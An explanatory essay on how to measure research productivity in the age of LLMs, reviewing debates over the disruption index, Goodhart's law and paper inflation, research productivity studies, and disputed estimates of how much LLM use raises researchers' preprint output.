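Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied by removing all papers without references, as the critics wanted. The average paper still fell by 15.5 percentile points in disruptiveness between 1945 and 2010. They also ran the critics' statistical model on the original data and found a drop of 0.082, close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). Finally, they looked up the critics' 100 papers in Web of Science, the database they had used for their own study, and found 48 of them, 45 with recorded references.

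Nature published the critique and a reply together on August 12, 2026. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says that one in five works in the critics' sample is not research but an item such as an editorial, obituary or children's book. According to The Economist, Holst says the critique also holds for Web of Science, while Funk says the critics reconstructed those data improperly. VUB, Holst's university, says that almost the entire decline disappears, but that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. The critique's title called the data errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline in 2024, but was softened for publication to say that they "can partially drive" it.

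So the original charts overstated the fall, but some of it remains after the bad records are removed. The second objection is that reference lists have grown, which may explain the remaining fall without any change in science itself. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that the average paper in Nature had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020.

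Suppose Mara had added a dozen famous papers to A's references, raising R from 30 to 300. The score would fall from 0.10 to 6/330, or about 0.02. If four of the papers that cite A also cited one of the famous ones, they would move from F to B, and the score would become (14 − 16)/330, just below zero, even though A's contribution to science would be the same.

After allowing for this, Petersen and colleagues found that disruption rose slightly between 2005 and 2015. Their result doesn't cover the earlier decades, when the original study found the steepest decline. Park and colleagues did adjust for the number of references, but they assumed a straight-line relationship between that number and disruption scores. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) finds that scores drop steeply up to about 30 references and then level off. A straight line fits that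 pattern badly, so the adjustment could leave some of the effect of reference counts in the results.

There is evidence beyond this one dataset. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. The researchers who wrote the original study also worked on this paper, and many of the 105 studies use versions of the same index, so they may share its faults. The more useful studies don't rely on citations. One analyzed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. But *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980.

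Even if the average disruption score has really fallen, the number of breakthroughs may not have. One of the listed studies found that the share of papers scoring above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers held steady. If a field's output grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 and it still produces 100 breakthroughs a year, the share of breakthroughs falls from 10% to 1%. LLMs could lower any average in the same way by adding ordinary papers.

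In the fall of 2026, the argument moved on to the index itself. Huang and Xie proposed a version that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores. Their version reverses an influential finding that small teams are more disruptive than large ones. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, object that it makes nearly everything important look disruptive. They cite a Nobel-winning 1995 experiment that created a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from sodium atoms shortly after another group had done so with rubidium. The experiment scores −0.55 on the old index, which fits work that extended a discovery, but +0.61 on the new one, because the reference to the rubidium experiment counts no more than references to much less important papers.

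In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested eight versions of the disruption index in November, using papers that had won major prizes or that experts had named as breakthroughs. They measured how often a randomly chosen honored paper outscores a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. The original index averaged 47%, Huang and Xie's version 88%, and a plain count of citations 95%. Adding a disruption index to the citation count rarely helped. The test puts the original index at a disadvantage, since prizes also go to work that builds on earlier discoveries, and fame brings citations. Still, a funder who wants to find important papers currently has little reason to use a disruption index.

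### Expert judgment and practical use

Some countries ask experts to read the work. In Britain's Research Excellence Framework, last completed in 2021, panels graded research for originality, significance and rigor, and the results help determine how much block funding each university gets. Universities submitted an average of 2.5 pieces of work per full-time researcher, so Mara's department might submit only papers A and C. Because of this limit, publishing more doesn't help unless the new work is better.

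Expert assessment is the only one of these methods that checks whether a paper's argument is sound. It is also slow and expensive, and experts disagree, favor familiar approaches and can be swayed by a famous name. Journals and grant competitions don't limit the number of submissions, so reviewers have to deal with everything that arrives.

Another approach is to measure use outside science, most often by counting the patents that cite a paper. If a patent cites Mara's paper B, that suggests someone saw a commercial use for the work, which a citation from another academic does not. But patents take years to appear, and theoretical mathematics and history produce hardly any. The NIH study by Azoulay and colleagues used patents to measure medical research, where this method works best.

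### Goodhart's law and papers that cost almost nothing

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed a version of it in the 1970s, about governments that tried to steer the economy by controlling the money supply.

Paper counts used to track knowledge reasonably well because faking a contribution took nearly as much work as making one. If a sound paper took 400 hours and an empty but presentable one took 200, a researcher could publish twice as many papers by giving up on finding anything. If an LLM cuts those times to 300 hours and 2 hours, the same researcher can publish 150 times as many, and the count becomes a very poor measure of what anyone has learned.

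Suppose Mara spends a day having an LLM write four papers that contain nothing new. She is the only author, each one cites all four of her earlier papers, and nobody else ever cites them.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, whole count | 4 | 8 |
| Papers, fractional count | 2 | 6 |
| Citations | 45 | 61 |
| Field-adjusted citations, total | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| Field-adjusted citations, mean | 1.25 | 1.20 |
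| h-index | 3 | 4 |
| Papers with unusual combinations | 1 | up to 5 |
| Papers that coined a reused phrase | 1 | up to 4 |
| Disruption index of paper A | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Patents that cite her papers | 1 | 1 |
| Expert grade of her two best papers | no change | no change |

Fractional counting is fairer among honest coauthors, but Mara's fractional count triples because she wrote the new papers alone. The disruption index of paper A rises because the new papers cite it but none of its references. Mara can raise the novelty scores just by telling the LLM to cite unrelated journals and to use a phrase from each new paper in the next.

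The mean citation score is the hardest of the automatic measures to inflate, since every new paper without citations lowers it. If the database ignored self-citations, Mara's mean score would fall to 0.63, and her total citations and h-index wouldn't change. She could get around that by trading citations with a friend. If everyone in her field did so, they would publish a great many useless papers, but the field's average would rise too, and the adjusted scores would end up roughly where they started.

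SciELO's *The Future of the Scientific Article in the Age of AI* describes "paper mills", businesses that already use AI to produce coherent articles with invented data and images at almost no cost. It also cites an estimate, based on abstracts published through 2024, that at least 13.5% of biomedical articles show signs of LLM writing. That estimate doesn't measure how many articles lack substance, because many researchers use an LLM to polish sound work.

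Expert grades and patent counts are harder to inflate this way because someone else has to spend time or money before the number goes up. But a panel can still miss a well-written fraud, and a company can file patents to impress investors.

### Output per researcher, per hour and per dollar

Research productivity also depends on what output is divided by. Economists who study whole industries often use economic growth per researcher, but studies of AI tools mostly measure papers or tasks per person, per hour worked or per dollar spent.

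A hypothetical team of four researchers works 6,000 hours a year on research and publishes 12 papers. Salaries and other costs come to $500,000. The table shows three ways that AI could change the team's work.

| Case | Papers | Research hours | Total cost | Papers per researcher | Papers per 1,000 hours | Papers per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 12 | 6,000 | $500,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
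| $20,000 of AI tools; saved time goes to teaching | 12 | 4,800 | $520,000 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| $400,000 of computing for AI agents | 18 | 6,000 | $900,000 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| $100,000 of computing; unpaid overtime to check the results | 15 | 8,000 | $600,000 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

In the second row, output per researcher stays the same, output per hour rises and output per dollar falls. The fall in output per dollar depends partly on how the university accounts for salaries. The team does more teaching for the same salaries, and if the university moved the pay for that extra teaching to its teaching budget, research would look cheaper than before.

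With the AI agents, the team publishes 50% more per person and per hour, so a study that left out computing costs would show a large gain. But the team publishes 17% less per dollar. The six extra papers cost about $67,000 each, compared with an average of $42,000 before, and the team would need to publish 22 papers to do better per dollar than it did without AI. Falling computing prices could change that quickly. If the same computing cost $200,000, the 18 papers would cost $700,000, and the team would publish 2.6 papers per $100,000, slightly more than it did without AI.

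The last row shows the opposite error. Output per researcher and per dollar both rise, but only because people work a third more hours for the same pay.

All of these figures give every paper equal weight. If the six extra papers from the AI agents were as empty as Mara's, the team would still have 12 useful papers, now at $75,000 each.

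## Whether more papers have meant more knowledge

The number of papers was rising fast before LLMs could write papers. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Gomez Barreiro and colleagues, 2024) counted about 2.8 million articles in the main databases for 2022, 47% more than for 2016, while the number of working scientists grew little, if at all. If more papers mean more knowledge, the benefits of research should have grown too. Economists have looked for that growth in computer chips, crops, medicine and national income. The best-known result is discouraging, though economists disagree about what it means.

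### Progress per researcher

The result comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which had circulated since 2017 as a working paper. It defines research productivity as

growth rate / effective number of researchers

where the effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average income of a college-educated man. Dividing by a skilled wage converts dollars into people, including dollars that went to equipment.

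Suppose an industry spends $200 million a year on research when a skilled worker earns $100,000. Dividing spending by the wage gives 2,000 effective researchers. If the industry's product improves by 4% a year, each 1,000 researchers produce 2 percentage points of improvement. Years later the industry spends $1.2 billion, a skilled worker earns $150,000, and the product still improves by 4% a year. The industry now has 8,000 effective researchers, and each 1,000 produce half a percentage point. Research productivity has fallen by three quarters even though progress hasn't slowed.

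Bloom and colleagues found this pattern almost everywhere they looked.

| Area | Growth rate measured | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 18 times higher | 18 times lower |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 23 times higher | 52 times lower |
| Corn, including crop protection | Yield per acre | 5.3 times higher | 12 times lower |
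| Cotton, including crop protection | Yield per acre | 1.7 times higher | 1.7 times higher |
| US economy, since the 1930s | Total factor productivity | 23 times higher | 41 times lower |

Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that more workers and machines don't explain. At the rate of decline in the last row, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed. Most of the 41-fold fall comes from the rise in research effort, and less than a factor of two comes from slower growth.

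The medical findings are the most relevant to whether more papers have meant more knowledge, because Bloom and colleagues used the number of papers to measure research effort. They measured the results of that effort by estimating how many years of life Americans gained as fewer of them died of a given disease. The next table shows how much each measure changed, calculated from their figures.

| Disease | Papers per year | Years of life gained |
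|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5 times higher | 2.9 times higher |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9 times higher | 0.7 times the earlier level |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1 times higher | About the same |

Heart research kept working, and the yearly gain in years of life was large. But that gain stayed about the same while the number of papers published each year rose fivefold. For cancer as a whole, the gains nearly kept up with the number of papers over the full period, but only because of the early years. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain per published clinical trial fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one.

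These comparisons are rough, because deaths also depend on smoking, screening and who can afford treatment, and research may take decades to save lives. They also compare papers from all over the world with deaths in the United States alone. Still, the paper count would have been a badly misleading measure of progress against breast cancer or heart disease.

The figures for new drugs are a little more encouraging. The number of drugs approved per effective researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, but by 2014 it had recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level.

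Falling research productivity doesn't by itself make a field a bad investment. Each doubling of research effort in chips went with a more than thirtyfold increase in transistors per chip, while in the whole economy each doubling went with a rise in productivity of roughly a quarter. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so fast in chips because strong demand for better chips led companies to keep adding researchers.

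Research productivity in the chip industry as a whole fell between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on the estimate. A post on the blog Nintil suggests that some chip companies may have got worse at research, because Intel's productivity fell 347-fold. But Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so the calculation for Intel starts from almost nothing.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a more serious objection by questioning whether percentage growth should be the benchmark at all. A researcher who adds 2% to a large number adds more than one who adds 2% to a small number. If transistors per chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, the count rose about three-million-fold, and research productivity, measured as transistors added per effective researcher, rose more than 150,000-fold.

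The same change matters much less for corn. Assuming yields doubled, the fall in seed research productivity shrinks from 52-fold to about 26-fold. The medical figures already count years of life instead of percentages, so the change doesn't affect them. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their evidence is much stronger for that claim than for the claim that ideas are getting harder to find.

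### Patents per dollar

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, argue that Bloom and colleagues measured two things at once, how well research produces ideas and how well those ideas produce growth. Disappointing growth could result from a problem at either step. Fort and colleagues matched Census records on American firms to their patents from 1977 to 2016 and examined each step separately.

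In the first step, they found no decline. Patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for inflation, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Two measures meant to adjust for quality also rose, though less steadily. One counted citations from other firms' patents, and the other counted "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Publicly traded companies produced fewer patents per dollar at the end than at the start, which may explain why studies of those companies alone reach more pessimistic conclusions.

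They also estimated how a firm's patents change when it spends more on research. In the late 1970s, 1% more research spending went with 0.26% more patents, and by the 2010s it went with 0.48% more. So a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents in the earlier period and 39% more in the later one. The return to extra spending has improved, but in both periods a firm's second million dollars brought far fewer patents than its first.

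In the second step, firms whose patent stocks grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken over time. An extra ten percentage points of patent growth over five years was associated with an extra 1.2 points of growth in sales per worker at the start of the period and 3.7 points at the end.

The change was in the part of growth that patents didn't predict. After the early 2000s, something common to all firms held sales down. The Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, lists some possible causes in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*: ideas spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, slower growth in the supply of workers since the 1970s, which has held down the rate at which new companies start, and large firms using political connections to keep competitors out. An essay in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas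 may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

Patents are a questionable measure of ideas for the same reasons papers are. A firm can patent trivial things to block competitors, and much useful knowledge never becomes a patent. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had become less substantive, their link to growth should have weakened. This check is reasonable but not conclusive, because firms growing for other reasons may have more money to spend on patents.

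Nor do the two results contradict each other as much as the titles suggest. Take an invented country:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 200 |
| New patents per year | 50 | 150 |
| Existing patents | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| New patents per researcher | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Growth in the stock of patents | 5% | 1.5% |

Each researcher produces 50% more patents, as in Fort and colleagues, yet twice as many researchers bring less than a third of the growth, as in Bloom and colleagues. This can't fully explain the disagreement between the two papers, because Fort and colleagues find that the growth rate of the actual American patent stock has risen. Their inflation adjustment doesn't explain it either. They use consumer prices instead of skilled wages. If wages rise faster than prices, that choice makes research look more expensive, which works against their conclusion.

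Rivalry between firms may explain more. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) finds that the return on research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that research also seems to have become obsolete faster as technological competition intensified. If a firm's new product mainly replaces a rival's product from two years earlier, the firm can earn a good return on research that adds little to national growth.

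Who is right matters to funders. Tools that make research cheaper address the real problem if ideas are hard to find. But if ideas are plentiful and spread slowly, having more of them will add less to growth than their number suggests, and the Economic Innovation Group expects this limit to apply to ideas from AI too. However, Fort and colleagues studied private firms and patents, so their results are little evidence of whether a university's next thousand papers will contain much new knowledge.

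### Too many papers to read

A paper can also fail to add to knowledge because nobody notices it. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects, and found that as a field publishes more papers per year, a growing share of citations goes to papers that are already famous.

| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 1% of papers | Citations to the bottom half |
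|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also change less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans found that the correlation between a field's ranking of its 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top papers were cited as often each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% were cited about 17% less each year.

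They propose two mechanisms, both based on researchers' limited time to read. In the first, readers and reviewers with too many papers judge each one by how it relates to work they already know. Authors respond by tying their papers to famous ones, and an idea that doesn't fit familiar work is less likely to get published or read.

Suppose every researcher reads 200 papers a year, chosen at random from the field. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, two colleagues will have read about 40 of the same papers. In a field that publishes 100,000, they will probably have read none of the same papers, so the only work they can discuss together is the classics.

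The second mechanism is competition among new ideas. A paper in a small field can build a following gradually, as one group picks it up and others find it in that group's references. If too many papers arrive at once, they compete for readers before any of them has spread through the field. The timing fits this account. Among papers from 1980 that eventually became some of the most cited in their fields, the typical one took about nine years to do so in a small field and less than a year in the largest. A paper that started slowly in the largest field probably never became one of the most cited.

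Chu and Evans also report that new papers in large fields score lower on the disruption index. The numbers behind the shares are less alarming than the shares themselves.

| Papers per year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

Larger fields still produce a greater number of highly disruptive papers, but these make up a much smaller share of the total. Going from 10,000 papers to 100,000 adds 240 highly disruptive ones, or one for every 375 extra papers. The exact rate is not very reliable because the index has problems, including its sensitivity to long reference lists.

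The study can't establish that large numbers of papers cause any of this. As Chu and Evans acknowledge in a supplement, a young field may try many directions until it settles on a good one, and that success may then attract both the citations and the growth. They did find that field size had an effect beyond that of time, and even veteran researchers cited the classics more as their fields grew, which supports the attention theory. But a field with 100,000 papers a year is made up of many smaller communities, and new ideas may be doing well within them without ever reaching the top of the whole field's citation rankings.

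Most of the burden of an extra paper falls on people other than its authors, first reviewers and then readers. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimate in *A billion-dollar donation* that researchers spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. Hanson and colleagues found that some publishers grew fastest by running many special issues, which are collections of articles on a theme, and by cutting the time between submission and acceptance. Journals' average citation scores rose in the same years, which made those scores less useful for telling good journals from bad.

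Chu and Evans suggest that universities reward fewer, deeper papers and that leading journals give more space to work outside the established canon. They don't think the answer is simply to publish less, since a researcher who did so alone would lose out to colleagues who didn't.

### What happened when money followed the count

Some governments and universities have paid for papers directly. In the early 1990s, Australia began giving universities part of their research money according to how much they published. Linda Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) found that the country's share of the world's papers had risen by 25% in a decade. But Australia fell from sixth in 1988 to tenth in 1993 in a ranking of 11 rich countries by citations per paper. Butler blamed funding formulas that were based on the number of papers and gave little weight to their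 quality.

This became a standard warning against paying for output. Then van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with data covering a longer period and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia's share of papers had grown, and that the citation impact of its papers had improved after the new funding system arrived. They also had trouble finding the decline when they tried to reconstruct Butler's data. Butler replied that they had misunderstood the Australian context.

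The timing fits Butler's explanation poorly. The fall in the ranking was complete by 1993, so a policy from the early 1990s had very little time to change what researchers did, let alone how often others cited them. Butler did, however, describe a broader culture of evaluation that began earlier. The re-analysis also has a weakness, because citations could have improved for many reasons and there is no way to observe how Australia would have done without the formula. The evidence is too uncertain to support a strong claim in either direction.

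Even if Butler's figures are right, a lower average doesn't have to mean less knowledge. If a country publishes 25% more papers, the average value of a paper can fall by up to 20% without reducing the total value.

Cash bonuses offer a cleaner test because they reward individual papers. They were common at Chinese universities, where *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) found payments from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. The average for a paper in Nature or Science was nearly $44,000 in 2016. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) found that countries that introduced such bonuses submitted about 46% more papers to Science but did not get more accepted. Rewards tied to careers, such as promotion, were associated with more submissions and more accepted papers.

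With a cash bonus for papers, a country that used to submit 100 papers to the journal and have five accepted would submit 146 and still have five accepted. Editors and reviewers would have 46% more papers from that country to assess, and readers would gain nothing. At a less selective journal, many of the extra papers would probably have been published, and the bonus would have looked like a success. In 2020 the Chinese government told universities and research institutes to stop paying cash for papers.

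### If progress depends on the best results

The number of papers and the amount of knowledge can grow at different rates, even if every paper is honest and no effort is wasted. Whether they do depends on how the values of individual results combine.

If the value of each paper adds to the total, twice as many papers of the same quality contain twice as much knowledge. But people often use only the best result. A doctor prescribes the best available drug, and an engineer uses the fastest known algorithm. In that case, going from 1,000 attempts to 2,000 helps only as much as it improves the best one.

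The answer depends on how rare very valuable results are. Under an exponential distribution, each increase in value by the amount of the average makes a result about 2.7 times as rare. The expected best of n attempts is then

average value × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

Under a Pareto distribution with index 2, a result that is ten times as valuable is only a hundred times as rare, so extreme successes are much more common. The expected value of the best of n results grows with the square root of n.

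| Attempts | Total value | Best result, exponential | Best result, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 28 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 8.2 | 40 |
| Increase | 100% | 9% | 41% |

All values are multiples of the average. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the total in both cases, but the best result improves by 9% in the exponential case and 41% in the Pareto case.

The table is based on the extra attempts being as good as the original ones. If the additional 1,000 are worth half as much on average, they raise the expected value of the best attempt by about 12% in the Pareto case and about 0.01% in the exponential case. Making all of the original 1,000 attempts 20% more valuable would make the best one 20% more valuable in both cases. In the exponential case, that is more than twice the gain from doubling the number of attempts.

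Research values probably have a fairly heavy tail. Bloom and colleagues note that only two or three of the new drugs approved in a year become commercial successes. Their result for the whole economy would also fit a Pareto distribution, in which every doubling of attempts brings the same percentage gain. But they found a gain of about a quarter for each doubling, which corresponds to a Pareto index of about 3 and means fewer extreme successes than in the table.

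Most papers are never the best at anything, but there is a good case that they still matter. In the traditional view, which Chu and Evans describe but oppose, each paper adds a grain of sand to a pile until there is an avalanche. A modest paper may also supply data that someone else needs. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, on about 170,000 structures, few of them famous, that other laboratories had worked out and shared over decades.

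Ordinary papers also check earlier ones. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points, give or take 4. Three more trials of the same size would cut that margin to about 2, and doctors could be much more confident that the drug works. None of the three would count as a discovery, and they would have no value in a model based only on the best result. The main value of a student's first paper may also be what the student learned by working on it.

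This defense applies only to papers that contain new data, check something or teach someone, so it doesn't cover the four empty ones that Mara, the invented biologist, had an LLM write in a day.

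## How much AI tools raise researchers' output

LLMs came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and writing was probably the first task where they saved researchers much time. If researchers spent that time on research, they should have published more papers each.

The 2024 preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* should not count as evidence of how much AI raises research output. It reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials, but in May 2025 MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

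Most of the remaining evidence comes from counting papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from the archives arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

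### Preprints before and after the first sign of an LLM

There is no record of which researchers use LLMs, so Kusumegi and colleagues inferred it from the writing in abstracts. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite human-written abstracts from before 2023, then compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. If a word is four times as common in the rewrites, each use of it in a new abstract is some evidence that an LLM helped. Their detector combines the evidence from all the words into a score and flags the paper if the score is above a threshold.

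An author counts as an adopter from the month of their first flagged preprint. The researchers compared adopters' output before and after that month with the output of similar authors who had no flagged preprints, a method economists call an event study. Suppose adopters averaged 10 preprints before adoption and 15 over an equally long period afterwards, while similar non-adopters went from 10 to 11. Adopters' output rose by 50% and non-adopters' by 10%, so the estimated gain from adoption is 1.5/1.1 − 1, or about 36%.

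The event study compares adopters with their own past and removes trends they share with non-adopters. This is much better than comparing people who use LLMs with people who don't, because productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools. The study also excludes the core subfields of AI research, where the number of papers was growing fast for other reasons.

They found that adopters posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The gains were larger for people who probably write in a second language. Authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia gained 43.0% on arXiv and about 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries, with names the researchers classed as Caucasian, gained between 23.7% on arXiv and 46.2% on SSRN.

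That pattern makes sense if LLMs mainly make it easier to write in English, but names and workplaces are a crude guide to someone's first language. The comparison that would best separate language from other differences is between authors with Asian names who worked in English-speaking countries and those who worked in Asia. If language explains the pattern, the first group should have gained less, but the difference was statistically significant only on bioRxiv.

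### How the first flagged paper creates a false gain

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (May 2026) that this method would show a gain even if LLMs had no effect, because the month of "adoption" depends on how many papers a researcher posts.

If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is

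1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the original study's data, p is about 0.147, so the chance of adoption is 15% in a month with one paper and 38% in a month with three. The month of adoption therefore tends to be a busy one. The published chart left out that month, and when Renault and colleagues ran the original code and put it back, output jumped sharply in the month of adoption.

Leaving out the busy month doesn't solve the problem, because the months before it are skewed toward low output. By definition, an author had no flagged papers before the first one, and a month with few papers is more likely to have no flagged ones. The months after adoption can include flagged papers, so output in them looks higher by comparison.

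An author whose habits never change might post half a paper a month on average, at random times. If the detector flags each paper with probability p = 0.147, the author averages 0.07 flagged papers and 0.43 unflagged papers a month. The month before the first flagged paper can't contain any flagged papers, so its expected total is 0.43 papers.

| Month | Expected number of papers |
|---|---|
| Month before the first flag | 0.43 |
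| Month of the first flag | 1.46 |
| Any later month | 0.50 |

Output seems to rise by 17%, from 0.43 to 0.50, although nothing has changed. Under these assumptions the false gain is always

−log(1 − p)

which is 0.16 for p = 0.147. The result is in log points, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two levels of output. For small changes, log points are close to percentages divided by 100, but the two drift apart as the numbers grow: 0.16 log points is 17%, and 0.36 is 43%.

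The false gain doesn't depend on how productive the author is, and a perfect detector wouldn't remove it. Renault and colleagues confirmed this with 1,000 simulations of 100,000 authors whose average output never changed. A standard statistical test showed a significant gain in 99.8% of cases when the team dated adoption by the first flag, and in 4.9% when it assigned the dates at random.

They then rebuilt the arXiv study from public data and repeated it with flags that had nothing to do with using an LLM.

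| What counted as adoption | Average gain in log points | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| First paper flagged by the LLM detector | 0.36 | 43% |
| First abstract with the word "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 | 45% |
| First paper flagged at random | 0.30 | 35% |
| First paper flagged by the LLM detector, 2020 to mid-2022 | 0.11 | 12% |

Writing the word "data" doesn't make researchers 45% more productive. The last row casts just as much doubt on the original study, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet and every flag was therefore a false positive.

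### What is left of the gain

These placebo tests show that the original numbers are too high, but not that the true gain is zero. The size of the false gain depends on the share of papers flagged, and the placebo tests flagged different shares from the detector. In the random test, flagging 10% of papers produced a false gain of 0.16 log points, flagging 20% produced 0.31 and flagging 30% produced 0.44. The detector flagged 14.7%, so the expected false gain is roughly 0.23. That is well above the 0.16 from the formula, but it still leaves about 0.13 of the 0.36 unexplained.

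Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied in August 2026 with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, which accepts that the false gain exists but corrects the comparison by flagging papers at random at exactly the detector's rate. The gain with the real detector was 0.119 log points higher than with random flags (95% confidence interval 0.068 to 0.169). The difference was 0.183 log points at a stricter threshold, where the detector flags only the 5.4% of papers that look most like an LLM's work.

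They argue that even these figures are too low. Random flags are most likely to land on people who post a lot. If LLMs do raise output, those people will include many real adopters, and the flags will pick up part of their gain. Real adopters were in fact 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among randomly flagged authors as chance would predict. This may also be why the random flags produced more than the formula allows, though uneven output could explain it too, since people often post several papers at once and then nothing for months.

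The reply also includes comparisons that avoid the problem. One identifies adopters from their 2023 papers and compares their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022, which excludes the low-output months before the first flag. Another keeps the event study but matches each new adopter with authors who posted the same number of papers that month and had not yet been flagged, including people who would adopt later. The controls' output in earlier months is then too low for the same reason, so the two errors cancel.

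| Comparison | Gain, usual threshold | Gain, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real detector against random flags at the same rate | 13% | 20% |
| 2024 against 2022, for authors flagged in 2023 | 17% | 25% |
| New adopters against authors without a flag so far | 7% | not given |

The 17% in the middle row matches the false gain in the worked example only by coincidence.

The before-and-after comparison has no control group, so its result includes any general rise in the number of preprints between 2022 and 2024. The researchers ran the same comparison on data from before ChatGPT and got −0.9% and 0.0%, which is reassuring. However, those data cover 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic disrupted research, so they may be a poor guide to normal years.

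The 7% in the last row (0.068 log points) comes from the most careful design. Kusumegi and colleagues call it a lower bound because some of the control group later started using LLMs, which would have raised that group's output. But the bound applies to the association between LLM use and output, not to the effect of LLMs on output. A professor who wins a grant, hires two postdocs and starts using an LLM in the same year will post more papers, and all these methods would attribute at least some of the increase to the LLM. Neither the original study nor the reply claims to measure cause and effect.

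The remaining estimates range from about 7% to 25% more preprints per author, compared with the 36% that the original study reported for arXiv. At those rates, a team that used to publish 12 papers a year would now publish 13 to 15.

The much larger gains on bioRxiv and SSRN depend on the same dating rule. Renault and colleagues rebuilt only the arXiv result, and the reply doesn't give corrected figures for each archive, so neither 52.9% nor 59.8% can be taken as the effect of using an LLM. The same problem affects the gap between groups of authors. People who write in a second language probably leave more LLM text in their abstracts. If the detector flagged 30% of one group's papers and 10% of another's, the formula would give false gains of 43% and 11%, even if LLMs helped neither group. I suspect some of the language effect is real, but the published gap could be much too wide.

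### Polished prose in weaker papers

Renault and colleagues did not dispute the original study's other main finding, about quality. Kusumegi and colleagues scored each abstract's complexity with a standard formula that counts long sentences and long words. They then checked whether preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of an LLM, but a worse chance among papers that the detector flagged. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. This matters because the scores covered rejected papers too and didn't depend on how long a journal took to decide.

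Complex prose used to be a weak but useful sign that the authors knew their subject, because it took effort and skill to write. An LLM can produce it for any paper, including one with little substance. However, the detector mostly misses authors who thoroughly rewrite the model's text, so the flagged papers probably include a disproportionate share of careless ones. The finding is best read as applying to LLM prose that authors left largely unchanged.

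A rise in preprints may overstate the rise in good papers. Suppose researchers who adopt AI tools post 15% more preprints, but the share that reviewers accept falls from 50% to 45%. The number of accepted papers then rises by only 3.5%, while reviewers have 15% more work.

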